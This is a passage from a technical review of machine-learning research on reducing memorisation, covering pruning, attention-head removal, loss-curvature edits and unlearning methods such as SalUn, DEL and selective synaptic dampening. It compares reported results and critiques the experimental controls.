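Pruning reduced recall and raised perplexity everywhere. Perplexity rose most when the attention layers, which let the model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, were pruned. Much of the recall lost there may therefore be ordinary damage, so these layers may be a worse place to prune than they first seem. Applying Sasi's ratio to the averages for this model gives 3.8 for the attention layers and 7.6 for pruning the whole model in one ranking, which is close to the 8 that Sasi got by rounding a smaller model. The comparison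 is rough because the models and prompts differ, but it gives no sign that small weights hold an unusual share of the memorised text.

Some rows can be compared at nearly equal perplexity. At 30% pruning, deleting an equal share of every layer left 1.2% of the sequences recited at a perplexity of 8.91, while pruning only the last quarter of the layers left 0.7% at 8.97. The averages for the other four models differ in the same direction. This hints at which layers recitation depends on, but it doesn't test whether small weights matter more to memorised data than other weights do. That would require a control with randomly chosen weights, which Gupta and colleagues did not include. Their measurements are also noisy. The same unpruned 410-million-weight model recited about 1.5% of the sequences in the tests for one pruning level and about 0.5% in the tests for the other.

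Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, found a similar role for late layers by a different method. They altered the attention in one layer at a time so that each token drew only on itself. In GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, altering one of the last layers greatly reduced recitation with almost no loss on benchmarks, while altering an early layer made the model produce nonsense. The effect was weaker in larger models. Late attention may help to retrieve memorised text. Another possible explanation is that a late change disturbs the output less, since their mathematical analysis indicates that later layers can amplify an early change. A small disturbance may be enough to break an exact recitation without affecting a benchmark score.

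### Removing attention heads that a benchmark doesn't need

Each attention layer consists of several heads, which have their own weights and can attend to different earlier tokens. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, looked for heads that a model could lose without getting worse at predicting Wikipedia text. They kept all the weights fixed and gave each head *h* in layer *l* a gate, which multiplies the head's output by 1 or 0. An adjustable number *α* determines the gate, and training sets it by minimising

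$$\max(0,\;L_{\mathrm{gated}}-L_{\mathrm{orig}}-\log r)+\lambda\sum_{l,h}\sigma(\alpha_{l,h})$$

where *σ* converts *α* to a value between 0 and 1, and the gate is open if this value exceeds 0.5. The first term penalises the gated model if its perplexity exceeds the original's by more than the factor *r*, which they set to 1. The second term, with strength *λ*, pushes gates to close. A head therefore stays open only if closing it would noticeably harm the predictions.

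They then counted how many memorised sequences each model could still continue exactly for 32 tokens. For comparison, they removed the same number of heads at random, repeated this five times with different selections, and averaged the results. Perplexity on Wikipedia text is in brackets.

| Model | Heads removed | Intact model | Redundant heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
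| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 (10.08) | 473 (9.16) | 330 (146.82) |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 (7.56) | 2,875 (7.32) | 4,326 (18.30) |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 (6.90) | 3,500 (6.73) | 4,751 (17.20) |

In GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, random removal left fewer memorised sequences than targeted removal did, but it also ruined the model, so counting recited sequences is not enough to judge a pruning method. Compared with the intact model, targeted removal reduced recall by 91% and slightly improved perplexity on Wikipedia text. Of the three studies that test pruning as a remedy for memorisation, this one comes closest to holding general performance constant.

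Its measure of general performance is narrow, however. The test passages were new, but they came from the same benchmark that had guided the choice of heads. Perplexity improved after 61% of the heads were removed, which suggests that the gates partly adapted the model to Wikipedia. The memorised sequences came from much broader collections of web text, and the model may have become worse at that kind of text in general. The paper doesn't report perplexity on unmemorised text from those collections, which would help to settle this. It does report the average lead of the model's top-ranked token over the second. In GPT-2-XL, removing the heads halved this lead on memorised text, from 7.68 to 3.86, but lowered it only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other text. This is some evidence that the effect is selective, although a model can become less accurate without becoming less confident.

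A second experiment chose which heads to remove using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The gates closed a different, smaller set of heads, and recall fell less. The larger Pythia model still recalled 7,222 sequences after losing 244 chosen heads, and 7,503 after losing as many random ones. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro infer that memorisation is spread across the attention heads and that recall falls with the number removed. For GPT-2-XL, the two experiments report identical counts after random removal, although one experiment removed 171 fewer heads than the other, so one set of counts is probably a copying error.

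### Pruning and fine-tuning an image generator

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect smaller models to memorise less. With a finite training set, the function that minimises the training loss reproduces the training images. The proof constructs a network for this function, and the network's size grows roughly in proportion to the number of training images. It also constructs a network for the function that would generate new images from the true distribution, and that network's size depends on the desired accuracy but not on the number of training images. The proof shows that these sizes are sufficient, but it doesn't rule out a smaller network that also memorises everything.

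To test the idea, the researchers trained a diffusion model with 72 attention heads on 5,000 small photographs. They scored each head by the average size of the gradient with respect to a switch on its output. This score is closely related to the weighted gradient. They deleted the lowest-scoring heads, then trained the model further on the same photographs. They counted a generated image as memorised if its nearest training image was at most a third as far away as the second nearest. They measured image quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images; lower is better.

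| Heads removed | Memorised images | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 15.5 |
| 20%, least important | 68.6% | 15.1 |
| 20%, random | 66.9% | 17.1 |
| 40%, least important | 58.6% | 16.5 |
| 40%, random | 55.7% | 20.2 |

Removing heads at random reduced copying slightly more than removing the same number with the lowest importance scores, but it also harmed image quality more. When image quality was similar, removing heads by importance reduced copying more. Removing the 40% of heads with the lowest scores led to less copying and a slightly better FID than removing 20% at random. The score therefore helps to find heads that can be removed with less harm to image quality, so more of them can be removed. It doesn't find heads that are especially responsible for copying.

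The further training complicates matters because it shows the model the same photographs again. Yuan and Zhang (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning*, found that fine-tuning a pruned classifier in this way can make it easier to infer who or what was in its training data. In their example, removing 70% of the weights and retraining widened the gap between the classifier's confidence on training images and on new ones. A model that copies less may therefore still be easier to attack by membership inference.

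### Location or capacity

Pruning could reduce recall by deleting the weights that store memorised data, or by leaving the network with too little capacity to hold and retrieve it. A random control can match targeted pruning in how many heads are removed or in how capable the model remains, but rarely in both. A better test would compare two equally large sets of heads whose removal leaves the model equally capable on a broad range of text. If removing one set reduced recall much more, the effect would depend on which heads were removed. None of the three studies includes this comparison. It would also be useful for testing methods that remove directions of low curvature instead of whole heads.

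In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) asked models factual questions with and without a text containing the answer. Pruning could remove about 30% of a model's weights before its accuracy without the text fell by 5% in relative terms, and about 60% before its ability to learn a pattern from examples in the prompt fell as much. Smaller models trained from scratch, without pruning, showed the same difference. This supports the capacity explanation, and it means that losing facts early after pruning does not necessarily show that the deleted weights stored them. The questions covered well-known facts, which probably appear many times in the training data, so rare passages might behave differently.

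Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, also conclude that the number of weights affects knowledge more than reasoning, but their results are mixed. Deleting half the weights of a 70-billion-weight model halved its score on questions that require stored knowledge, from 13.3 to 6.7. Its score on a logic test fell only from 79.8 to 71.6, but its score on competition mathematics fell from 65.6 to 23.3. Low-scoring weights evidently support some demanding skills as well as stored facts. *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) reports a similar pattern for pruning by magnitude, where removing small weights does more harm on harder tasks.

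Researchers get better evidence of where memorised data is located when they start from the memorised examples instead of from the parts a model can lose without performing worse overall. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) ranks attention heads by how much removing each one affects memorised text. Most of the important heads differed between subject areas, but in one model with 32 billion weights, about 1.4% of the heads were important in all of them. For image generators, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) reports that weakening a few heads with strong control over an image's content reduced copying more reliably than weakening random ones. Heads like these may retrieve memorised data that other weights store, and a score based only on what the model can do without would not necessarily select them.

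## Removing directions of low curvature

Pruning deletes whole weights or attention heads, but a memorised passage may depend on a particular combination of thousands of weights that also serve other purposes. Such a combination is a direction in weight space, and moving along it changes all of those weights at once in fixed proportions. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), at the interpretability company Goodfire, applied the low-importance rule to directions instead of single weights in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, the most developed case for the rule. When they removed the directions in which the loss was flattest on average, a language model stopped reciting nearly all of the memorised passages in their test.

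### Sharp on one example, flat on average

Earlier research seemed to suggest the opposite, because it linked memorisation to sharp curvature. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured how sharply the loss curves around each training image, averaged over the course of training. They validated it against Feldman and Zhang's published memorisation scores. The usual explanation is that a small disturbance disrupts an exact memory but not a general rule.

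Merullo and colleagues reconcile the two findings by distinguishing the curvature on one example from the average over the data. A direction can be like weight *b* in the earlier four-weight example, whose curvature was 25 on the memorised example but only 0.25 on average, lower than the average for the weight that served every example. Averaging dilutes the curvature of such sharp directions. Merullo and colleagues describe them as largely cancelling, but the curvature they measure is never negative, so it cannot cancel.

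The argument holds only if different memorised examples have different sharp directions. If half of all examples shared a sharp direction, with a curvature of 25 on each, its average curvature would be 12.5 and the edit would keep it. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this. It treats memorisation as fitting the parts of the data that are unrelated to the main signal, and these parts are on average at right angles to one another. However, word-for-word recall in language models may involve additional mechanisms, according to the paper.

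The evidence that single memorised examples are sharp is also less direct than it seems, because Garg and colleagues measured curvature by changing the image rather than the weights. For image generators, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that this kind of curvature can show when a model as a whole starts to memorise, but not how often it copies a particular image.

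### Estimating the curvature of a whole matrix

A weight matrix with 10,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs contains 40 million weights. A full table of its curvature would need an entry for every pair of weights, or 1.6 quadrillion in total. Merullo and colleagues avoid this by using K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), a 2015 method that Martens and Grosse designed to speed up training.

K-FAC uses the fact that the gradient of a single weight is a product. Let *a* be the list of inputs to the matrix for one token, and let *g* be the list of gradients of the loss with respect to the matrix's outputs. The gradient of the weight from input *j* to output *i* is then *g<sub>i</sub>a<sub>j</sub>*. The Fisher information averages products of such gradients. K-FAC averages the *a* and *g* parts separately and multiplies the results:

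$$F_W\approx G\otimes A,\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}],\quad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}]$$

The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of *G* multiplies every entry of *A*. For the matrix above, the two tables together have 116 million entries. The shortcut is exact only if the inputs and the gradients vary independently. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) tested it on small image classifiers, for which they could also compute the exact curvature. Edits guided by K-FAC preserved the classifiers' abilities about as well as edits guided by the exact values.

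The edit treats each chosen weight matrix *W* as follows.

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of training text and compute *A* and *G*. The gradients use next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, as the full definition of the Fisher information requires, so this step needs no labels.
2. Find the eigenvectors of *A* and *G*. Those of *A* are patterns of input at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue *μ<sub>j</sub>* is the average squared strength of pattern *j*. Those of *G* are patterns of output, with eigenvalues *λ<sub>i</sub>* that measure how strongly the loss responds to them.
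3. Rewrite the matrix in terms of these patterns as *C* = *U<sub>G</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>*WU<sub>A</sub>*, where the columns of *U<sub>G</sub>* and *U<sub>A</sub>* are the eigenvectors. The entry *C<sub>ij</sub>* is the strength with which the matrix turns input pattern *j* into output pattern *i*.
4. Rank all the pairs by *λ<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>j</sub>*, the estimated curvature.
5. Keep pairs from the top of the ranking until they account for a set share of the total curvature. Set all the other entries of *C* to zero and convert the result back into a weight matrix.

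A matrix with two inputs and two outputs can show the effect. Suppose the inputs usually rise and fall together, so their sum, the direction (1, 1), has an eigenvalue of 9, and their difference, the direction (1, −1), has an eigenvalue of 1. The loss responds more to output 1, which has an eigenvalue of 4, than to output 2, which has an eigenvalue of 1. The weights into output 1 are 3 and 1, which equal 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1). The weights into output 2 are 1 and 5, which equal 3 × (1, 1) − 2 × (1, −1).

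| Component | Coefficient | Curvature | Share of total | Kept at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of inputs to output 1 | 2 | 4 × 9 = 36 | 72% | Yes |
| Sum of inputs to output 2 | 3 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 18% | Yes |
| Difference of inputs to output 1 | 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 8% | No |
| Difference of inputs to output 2 | −2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2% | No |

After the edit, the weights into output 1 are 2 and 2, and those into output 2 are 3 and 3. All four weights have changed, but none is zero. For a typical input such as (1, 1), the outputs are still 4 and 6. For the unusual input (1, −1), the outputs were 2 and −4 and are now both 0. If the memorised examples have unusual inputs, the matrix no longer responds to them but responds to typical inputs as before. It also no longer responds to any other unusual input, even if that response was useful.

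The ranking uses only curvature, whereas Optimal Brain Damage also uses the size of the coefficient, estimating the increase in loss from a deletion as ½*hw*². In the example, this estimate is 4 for both removed components (after scaling the input patterns to length 1), because the last one has a quarter of the other's curvature but twice its coefficient. In *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an outside project to reproduce the edit on a smaller model, omrifahn plans to compare the original ranking with one that multiplies the curvature by the squared coefficient.

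### Recitation in language models

Merullo and colleagues used OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. They first checked whether memorised text activates the flat directions more strongly than other text does. In layer 22 of the model with 7 billion weights, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text did. Other text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly than memorised text did.

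They then edited layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32 layers, keeping 60% of the total curvature. In each layer, they edited two of the weight matrices in the MLP, the part that processes each token separately. For testing, they collected 1,000 passages that the model could continue exactly for 48 tokens after a 64-token prompt. They used half of these to choose the settings and the other half to measure the result. In a second test, the model had to produce only the last 8 tokens of 512 historical quotes, which they had not used to choose the settings.

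The main comparison is with BalancedSubnet, from *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2025). BalancedSubnet learns its mask by trial and error instead of computing it from a formula. Every weight starts with a random score. At each step, the method temporarily deletes the weights with the largest scores in each layer and runs the model on memorised and other sequences. It then adjusts the scores, but not the weights, to raise the loss on the memorised sequences and lower it on the others. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, a version without the second aim cut recitation from 53% to 10% but raised perplexity from 22.0 to 30.1. BalancedSubnet cut recitation to 9% with a perplexity of 23.0.

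Merullo and colleagues also tried a simpler edit based on the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions and orders them by how much each contributes to the matrix itself. The edit removes the directions that contribute least. This ordering is similar to ranking weights by magnitude and needs no data.

| Model and edit | Training passages recited | Quotes recited | Perplexity |
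|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, no edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular value cut | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 1 billion weights, no edit | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| Curvature edit | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| Singular value cut | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
| BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |

The curvature edit and BalancedSubnet differ most clearly on the quotes. The difference in length between the two tests doesn't explain the gap. Merullo and colleagues also measured the share of tokens that would have to change to turn the model's continuation into the original. For the curvature edit, this share was 0.70 on the training passages and 0.63 on the quotes. For BalancedSubnet, it was 0.86 and 0.18, so the model still reproduced most quotes nearly intact.

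Whether that counts against BalancedSubnet depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a model to recite less in general will prefer the curvature edit. Someone who has to remove 500 particular passages would want the quotes to survive, and the curvature edit damages much of what they want to keep. BalancedSubnet also preserved the model's ranking of likely next tokens on ordinary text better than the curvature edit did, and it gave lower perplexity in the smaller model. Its main defect is that the edited model often responds to memorised prompts with nonsense, repeating a single word.

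Exact recall is so fragile that these figures need a comparison. Sasi's ratio was about 8 for rounding to four bits. For the curvature edit on the larger OLMo model, it is about 19 on the training passages and 10 on the quotes. This suggests that the edit is more selective than rounding, but the models and passages differ. A fairer test would remove random directions from the same layers until perplexity rises by the same amount, but Merullo and colleagues report no such control.

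In the larger model, the singular value cut did about as well as the curvature edit on every measure in the table, and its ratios are 21 and 10. The curvature edit was clearly better only on the quotes in the smaller model. Merullo and colleagues suggest, but did not test directly, that a matrix's largest singular directions tend to line up with its most common input patterns. If so, the two methods would remove much the same things, and the low-importance rule would still hold, but estimating curvature would add little to it in large language models. The cut can occasionally produce odd text, such as sentences with missing function words, and Merullo and colleagues found two such cases among their sample outputs.

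The suppressed text may still be in the network. When Merullo and colleagues varied the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation roughly doubled, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens after the curvature edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 after BalancedSubnet. They do not claim to have removed the memories fully, and they expect that further training could bring some of them back.

### Images with wrong labels

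The results for image classifiers are stronger. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet after giving 10% of the training images random labels. They edited the MLPs in the first and last layers, keeping 75% of the curvature.

| Edit | Wrong labels reproduced | True labels given instead | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
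| Singular value cut | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

Damage alone could explain why the model stopped reproducing the wrong labels, but not why it then gave the true ones two-thirds of the time. A model that had never trained on these images with their wrong labels would probably classify them about as well as new images. The edited model comes close to this, with 66.5% accuracy on the mislabelled images and 71.7% on new ones. If the aim is to match a retrained model, this is much better evidence of success than a fall in recitation. Accuracy on new images also rose towards the 77.2% that the same kind of model reached when trained without wrong labels.

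Curvature also did better than singular values here, perhaps partly because random labels are an unusually clean case of memorisation, with nothing in common with the rest of the data. Merullo and colleagues also trained several versions of the model with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Stronger weight decay usually separated memorised images from others more sharply.

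### Lost arithmetic and rare facts

A language model has many abilities between word-for-word recall and general reasoning. Merullo and colleagues compared the edited 7-billion-weight model's scores with the original's on a range of benchmarks.

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
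| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Memorised text | 3–16% |

Scores on some arithmetic tests fell more than these ranges indicate. On a test of multi-step arithmetic, the score fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, which is 40% of the original score. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it fell from 67.5% to 44.7%, while BalancedSubnet left it at 61.0%. In one GSM8K problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On another benchmark, the score for mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the score for computer science stayed at about 26%.

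Facts show a similar pattern. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 types of fact, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive. Accuracy changed by only a few points on the most common types but fell by 78% in relative terms on chief executives. The ranking of fact types by frequency is approximate because it relies on an indirect measure from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

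The arithmetic losses have at least two possible explanations. The model may have memorised many sums, as people memorise multiplication tables, or it may compute them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues cannot tell which is right, and the edit would affect memorised sums and specialised mechanisms alike, because it removes any direction that few examples depend on. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the study, describes the flat directions as holding memorised content and other rarely used patterns, and calls the edit potentially heavy-handed.

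Ikram and colleagues use flat directions to add information rather than remove it. They change facts in a language model by training it further, but let the weights move only along directions that are flat on a reference set of text. General abilities fell by less than 1% on average. The two results are compatible, because adding something along a flat direction is different from deleting everything already stored there. Both fit the idea that a network can hold individual items in flat directions with little effect on its other behaviour.

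Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, derived the trade-off for a simple linear model. Each input has *r* informative features and *d* "barcode" features, which are pure noise. Because the barcodes differ between examples, the model can use them to memorise wrong labels. With *n* training examples, deleting the barcode part of the trained model reduces its expected error on new data by

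$$\Delta R=\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_{\xi})\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1}$$

where the first factor is the total variance of the label noise. For 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 100 barcodes, the reduction is about 11% of that variance.

In a real network nobody knows in advance which features are barcodes, so the edit has to go by curvature. An informative feature then blends into the barcodes if its variance is below

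$$1+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}$$

which is about 1.32 in this example, compared with a variance of 1 for each barcode. Removing the flattest directions removes such weak features as well. When few labels are wrong, the loss outweighs the gain and it is best to remove nothing. When many are wrong, removing some directions helps. This may be why the image classifier with 10% wrong labels improved after the edit, while the language models got worse at predicting ordinary text.

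### Which layers and which data

Estimating curvature requires no memorised examples, but choosing where to apply the estimate does. Merullo and colleagues tried single layers and combinations of up to three, with thresholds from 60% to 90%, and picked the settings using passages they knew the model had memorised. They hope that a better understanding will make this search unnecessary. For now, the need for it makes even repeating the study harder. In their project, Omrifahn notes that the paper doesn't name the layers edited in the smaller model, and plans to start from layers at a similar relative depth.

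Bernstein and colleagues tested the underlying idea in small networks, where they could compute the exact Fisher information of each layer. They trained an image classifier on 50,000 photographs and 500 images of random noise with random labels. In the first layer, keeping only the 45 sharpest directions left accuracy on the photographs near its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%. In the last layer, keeping only the sharpest directions did not separate the photographs from the noise images, however many were kept. Merullo and colleagues, however, got their best results in the vision transformer by editing the first and last layers together, so there is no general rule yet about which layers to edit.

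The data used to estimate curvature can also change the result. In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. When they computed the curvature only on correctly labelled images, the sharpest directions across the whole network were mostly used to predict the correct labels. When they used a sample of all the training data, this separation no longer held across the whole network, although some individual layers still showed it. Anyone who could leave out the wrongly labelled images would already know which examples the network had memorised. The problem may be smaller for language models, because any one memorised passage is a tiny share of the text, but passages that are repeated many times could raise the curvature of the directions used to memorise them.

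The same study casts some doubt on the explanation as well as the method. Bernstein and colleagues measured how much each training image contributed to the curvature of each direction in the first layer. As expected, ordinary photographs dominated the sharpest directions and noise images the flattest. But wrongly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportion to all directions. A wrongly labelled photograph still contains an ordinary dog or lorry, so the network may process it using the same early-layer directions as any other photograph.

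In a small transformer, however, the approach worked on a different kind of memorisation. The model first learned a general method for solving regression problems from examples in the prompt, then lost some of this ability as it memorised the problems in its training data. Keeping only the directions of highest curvature in one MLP recovered about half the lost performance on new problems. The same edit in an attention layer made the model worse.

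Bernstein and colleagues distinguish this kind of edit from unlearning, because it reduces memorisation in general and can't delete chosen examples. They also tried removing the sharpest directions of a single example's Fisher information. For an ordinary photograph, removing nine directions barely affected other examples. For a noise image, the same removal reduced accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, which suggests that memorised examples share some directions.

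## Choosing weights that matter most to the forget set

Someone who has to remove known examples can apply the forget-set rule, which means computing importance scores on those examples and changing the weights that score highest. The main danger is changing a weight like B in the first section's table, which scores highly only because it matters to all the data. Some methods leave this risk in place and repair the damage with further training on the retain set. Others try to avoid such weights by comparing each weight's score on the forget set with its score on the other data.

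### Gradients during training

Gradients are a natural starting point for choosing weights, because every memorised example changed the weights through its gradient. Maini and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after giving 10% of the photographs wrong labels. For each layer, they compared the size of the gradient from the mislabelled photographs with that from the correctly labelled ones. The two were about equal, although there were nine times as many correctly labelled photographs. No layer stood out for having a larger gradient from the mislabelled photographs. They found a similar pattern without any wrong labels when they compared typical photographs with a much smaller group of atypical ones.

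The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is −1 for exactly opposite directions, stayed below −0.75 in every layer for most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels. Maini and colleagues take this as a sign that learning the wrong labels interferes with learning the right ones.

Because the two gradients oppose each other, comparing their sizes is less informative than it seems. The combined gradient was much smaller than either part, which is possible only if the parts are about equally large. In any layer where they nearly cancel, the gradient from the mislabelled photographs will be about as large as the gradient from the others, whether or not that layer does most of the memorising. The retraining experiment described earlier is better evidence that no single layer holds the wrong labels, because the network kept them after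 most layers were reset one at a time.

The measurements also come from the middle of training, when the network reproduced fewer than a fifth of the wrong labels and its loss on them was high. Someone who wants to unlearn these photographs has only the finished network, which fits them closely. The gradients for these photographs are therefore small, and a score based on those gradients depends on the remaining error.

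In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) found that memorised paragraphs had larger gradients in the lower layers than other paragraphs did. These gradients show where a small change to the weights would most affect the memorised text, but the model may store the text elsewhere.

### Searching for channels one example at a time

Maini and colleagues' method for finding the neurons responsible for memorising a single example uses gradients more cautiously than most later methods. In the convolutional layers of an image classifier, it works on channels, each of which is a filter applied across the whole image, together with its output.

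At each step, the search picks the channel whose removal should raise the loss on the chosen photograph while keeping the average loss on a random batch of training data low. It switches that channel off, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the prediction changes. Networks are often sensitive to tiny, targeted disturbances, so the search averages the network's predictions over five noisy copies of the photograph. This makes it less likely to pick a channel whose removal changes the prediction only because of that sensitivity.

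Mislabelled photographs required an average of 5.1 removals and correctly labelled ones 15.7, which gives the ratio of about one to three mentioned earlier. Fewer than ten removals were enough for more than 90% of the mislabelled photographs. Accuracy on the rest of the training data was also about 10% higher after the removals for a mislabelled photograph than after those for a correctly labelled one.

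Maini and colleagues think a few channels are responsible for each wrong label. This view led them to design example-tied dropout, which trains a network to memorise in neurons chosen in advance. But a wrong label may also be easier to remove wherever it is stored, because the network's general patterns favour the true label. The smaller loss of accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, since removing five channels should do less damage than removing sixteen.

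The number of removals also identified mislabelled photographs with an AUC of 0.89, which is comparable to established methods. However, the search is a slow way to choose weights for unlearning because it has to run separately for every example in the forget set.

### SalUn and the largest gradients

*SalUn* (2023) replaces the search with a single ranking. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues, who compared it with several alternatives, describe the method as follows.

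1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the forget set for every weight in the finished model.
2. Rank the weights by the absolute size of this gradient and select a fixed share from the top, such as 30%.
3. Give the examples in the forget set random labels. Train the model on them and on the retain set together, but update only the selected weights.

In the earlier four-weight example, all the gradients are zero if the network fits every input exactly. If training instead stopped with each weight 0.01 away from its best value, each weight's gradient on the memorised input would be its curvature times 0.01, which is 0.25 for *b*, 0.01 for *a* and zero for *c* and *d*. SalUn would correctly select *b* first. But if *a* had a curvature of 30 on every input, its gradient would be 0.30 and SalUn would select *a* first, even though the network's fit to every input depends on it.

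Choosing the wrong weight does less harm in SalUn than in pruning, because SalUn adjusts the selected weights instead of deleting them, and training on the retain set pushes a wrongly chosen weight back towards a useful value. Since this training can compensate for poor choices, a good result after unlearning is weak evidence that the selected weights stored the forget set.

### Scoring and resetting whole channels

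Torkzadehmahani and colleagues propose Deletion by Example Localization (DEL) in place of SalUn. DEL uses channels and weighted gradients, as the slower search does, but with a single ranking, as in SalUn. Each weight's score is its weighted gradient on the forget set. A channel's score is the average of the *h* highest scores among its weights, so a channel can rank highly even if most of its weights have low scores. DEL adds channels from the top of the ranking until it reaches its budget, a set share of the network's weights. It then gives the weights in these channels new random values and trains them and the final classification layer on the retain set alone.

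To choose this design, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues tested both kinds of score on single weights and on channels. The forget set was 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, drawn from two of the ten classes, and the budget was 15% of the weights. The table shows the network's accuracy minus that of a retrained model, in percentage points. On the forget set, a positive number means the network forgot too little, and a negative one means it forgot too much.

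| What the method selects | Gradient size | Weighted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights | Forget set +7.6, new images −3.6 | Forget set −15.1, new images −11.6 |
| Whole channels | Forget set +12.3, new images −1.6 | Forget set −1.6, new images −4.4 |

Weighting the gradient brought the network much closer to the retrained model when the method selected channels, but moved it further away when the method selected single weights. The membership inference attack gave similar results. The share of forget-set images it classified as unseen differed from the retrained model's share by 3.3 points for DEL's combination and by 8.7 to 16.3 points for the others. However, DEL's combination lost more accuracy on new images than either version that used gradient size.

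Torkzadehmahani and colleagues had expected both of DEL's choices to help. They argue that any estimate of where a network memorises something is rough, so judging a whole channel is easier than judging each weight. If some of a channel's weights seem critical, including the rest smooths out errors. They regard the weighted gradient as the more conservative score, because a small weight is probably less important to the training data overall.

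That argument doesn't explain why the weighted gradient did so badly for single weights. The reason is probably that the size of the weight dominates the score for single weights, and resetting the largest weights throughout a network damages it badly, whatever those weights store. In another of their experiments, selecting the largest single weights without using gradients gave −15.5 points on the forget set and −10.8 on new images, almost the same as with the weighted gradient. Computing the weighted gradient on the whole training set instead of the forget set also made little difference.

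The same experiment shows that using the forget set to score weights may contribute little. With whole channels, accuracy on the forget set was 2.5 points too high for the weighted gradient on the full training set and 1.6 points too low for DEL. For a forget set drawn at random from all ten classes, the gap was 1.3 points for weight size, 1.7 for the weighted gradient on the full training set and 0.7 for DEL. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues note that a random forget set resembles the rest of the data, so scores computed on either should agree.

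A random forget set also consists mostly of ordinary images that the network would classify correctly without training on them. DEL may work well on these because it resets channels that are important in general and trains them again without the forget set, which partly retrains the network. Only a forget set of strongly memorised images would show whether DEL can find the channels that store them. According to Torkzadehmahani and colleagues, earlier work found that most unlearning methods do worse on such images.

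DEL came closer to the retrained model than SalUn did when each method could change 30% of the weights. The table again gives differences from the retrained model in percentage points. The "random labels" row shows SalUn's training procedure without its mask.

| Method | Weights updated | Forget set from two classes | New images | Random forget set | New images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | All | +5.6 | +1.6 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
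| Random labels | All | +1.6 | −4.3 | −1.7 | −4.9 |
| SalUn | 30% | +2.8 | −4.6 | +3.8 | −4.3 |
| DEL | 30% | −0.4 | −2.2 | −1.0 | −1.9 |

On both forget sets, SalUn's mask brought the network no closer to the retrained model than training all the weights on random labels did, although SalUn's choice of weights beat a random choice in a separate test. DEL differs from SalUn in its training procedure as well as its mask, so this table alone can't show how much of DEL's advantage comes from better localisation.

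On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, DEL was again closest to the retrained model on the forget set, but its accuracy on new images was 5.2 points lower. Training all the weights further on the retain set lost only 0.5 points on new images, but left accuracy on the forget set 7.0 points too high.

### Comparing importance on two sets of data

Selective synaptic dampening, or SSD, tries to leave generally important weights alone from the start. Foster and colleagues begin with a deliberately crude rule, which is to delete every weight that has any Fisher information on the forget set. As they point out, this would delete most of the weights and ruin the network. SSD therefore selects weight *i* only if

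$$F_i^{\mathrm{forget}}>\alpha\,F_i^{\mathrm{all}}$$

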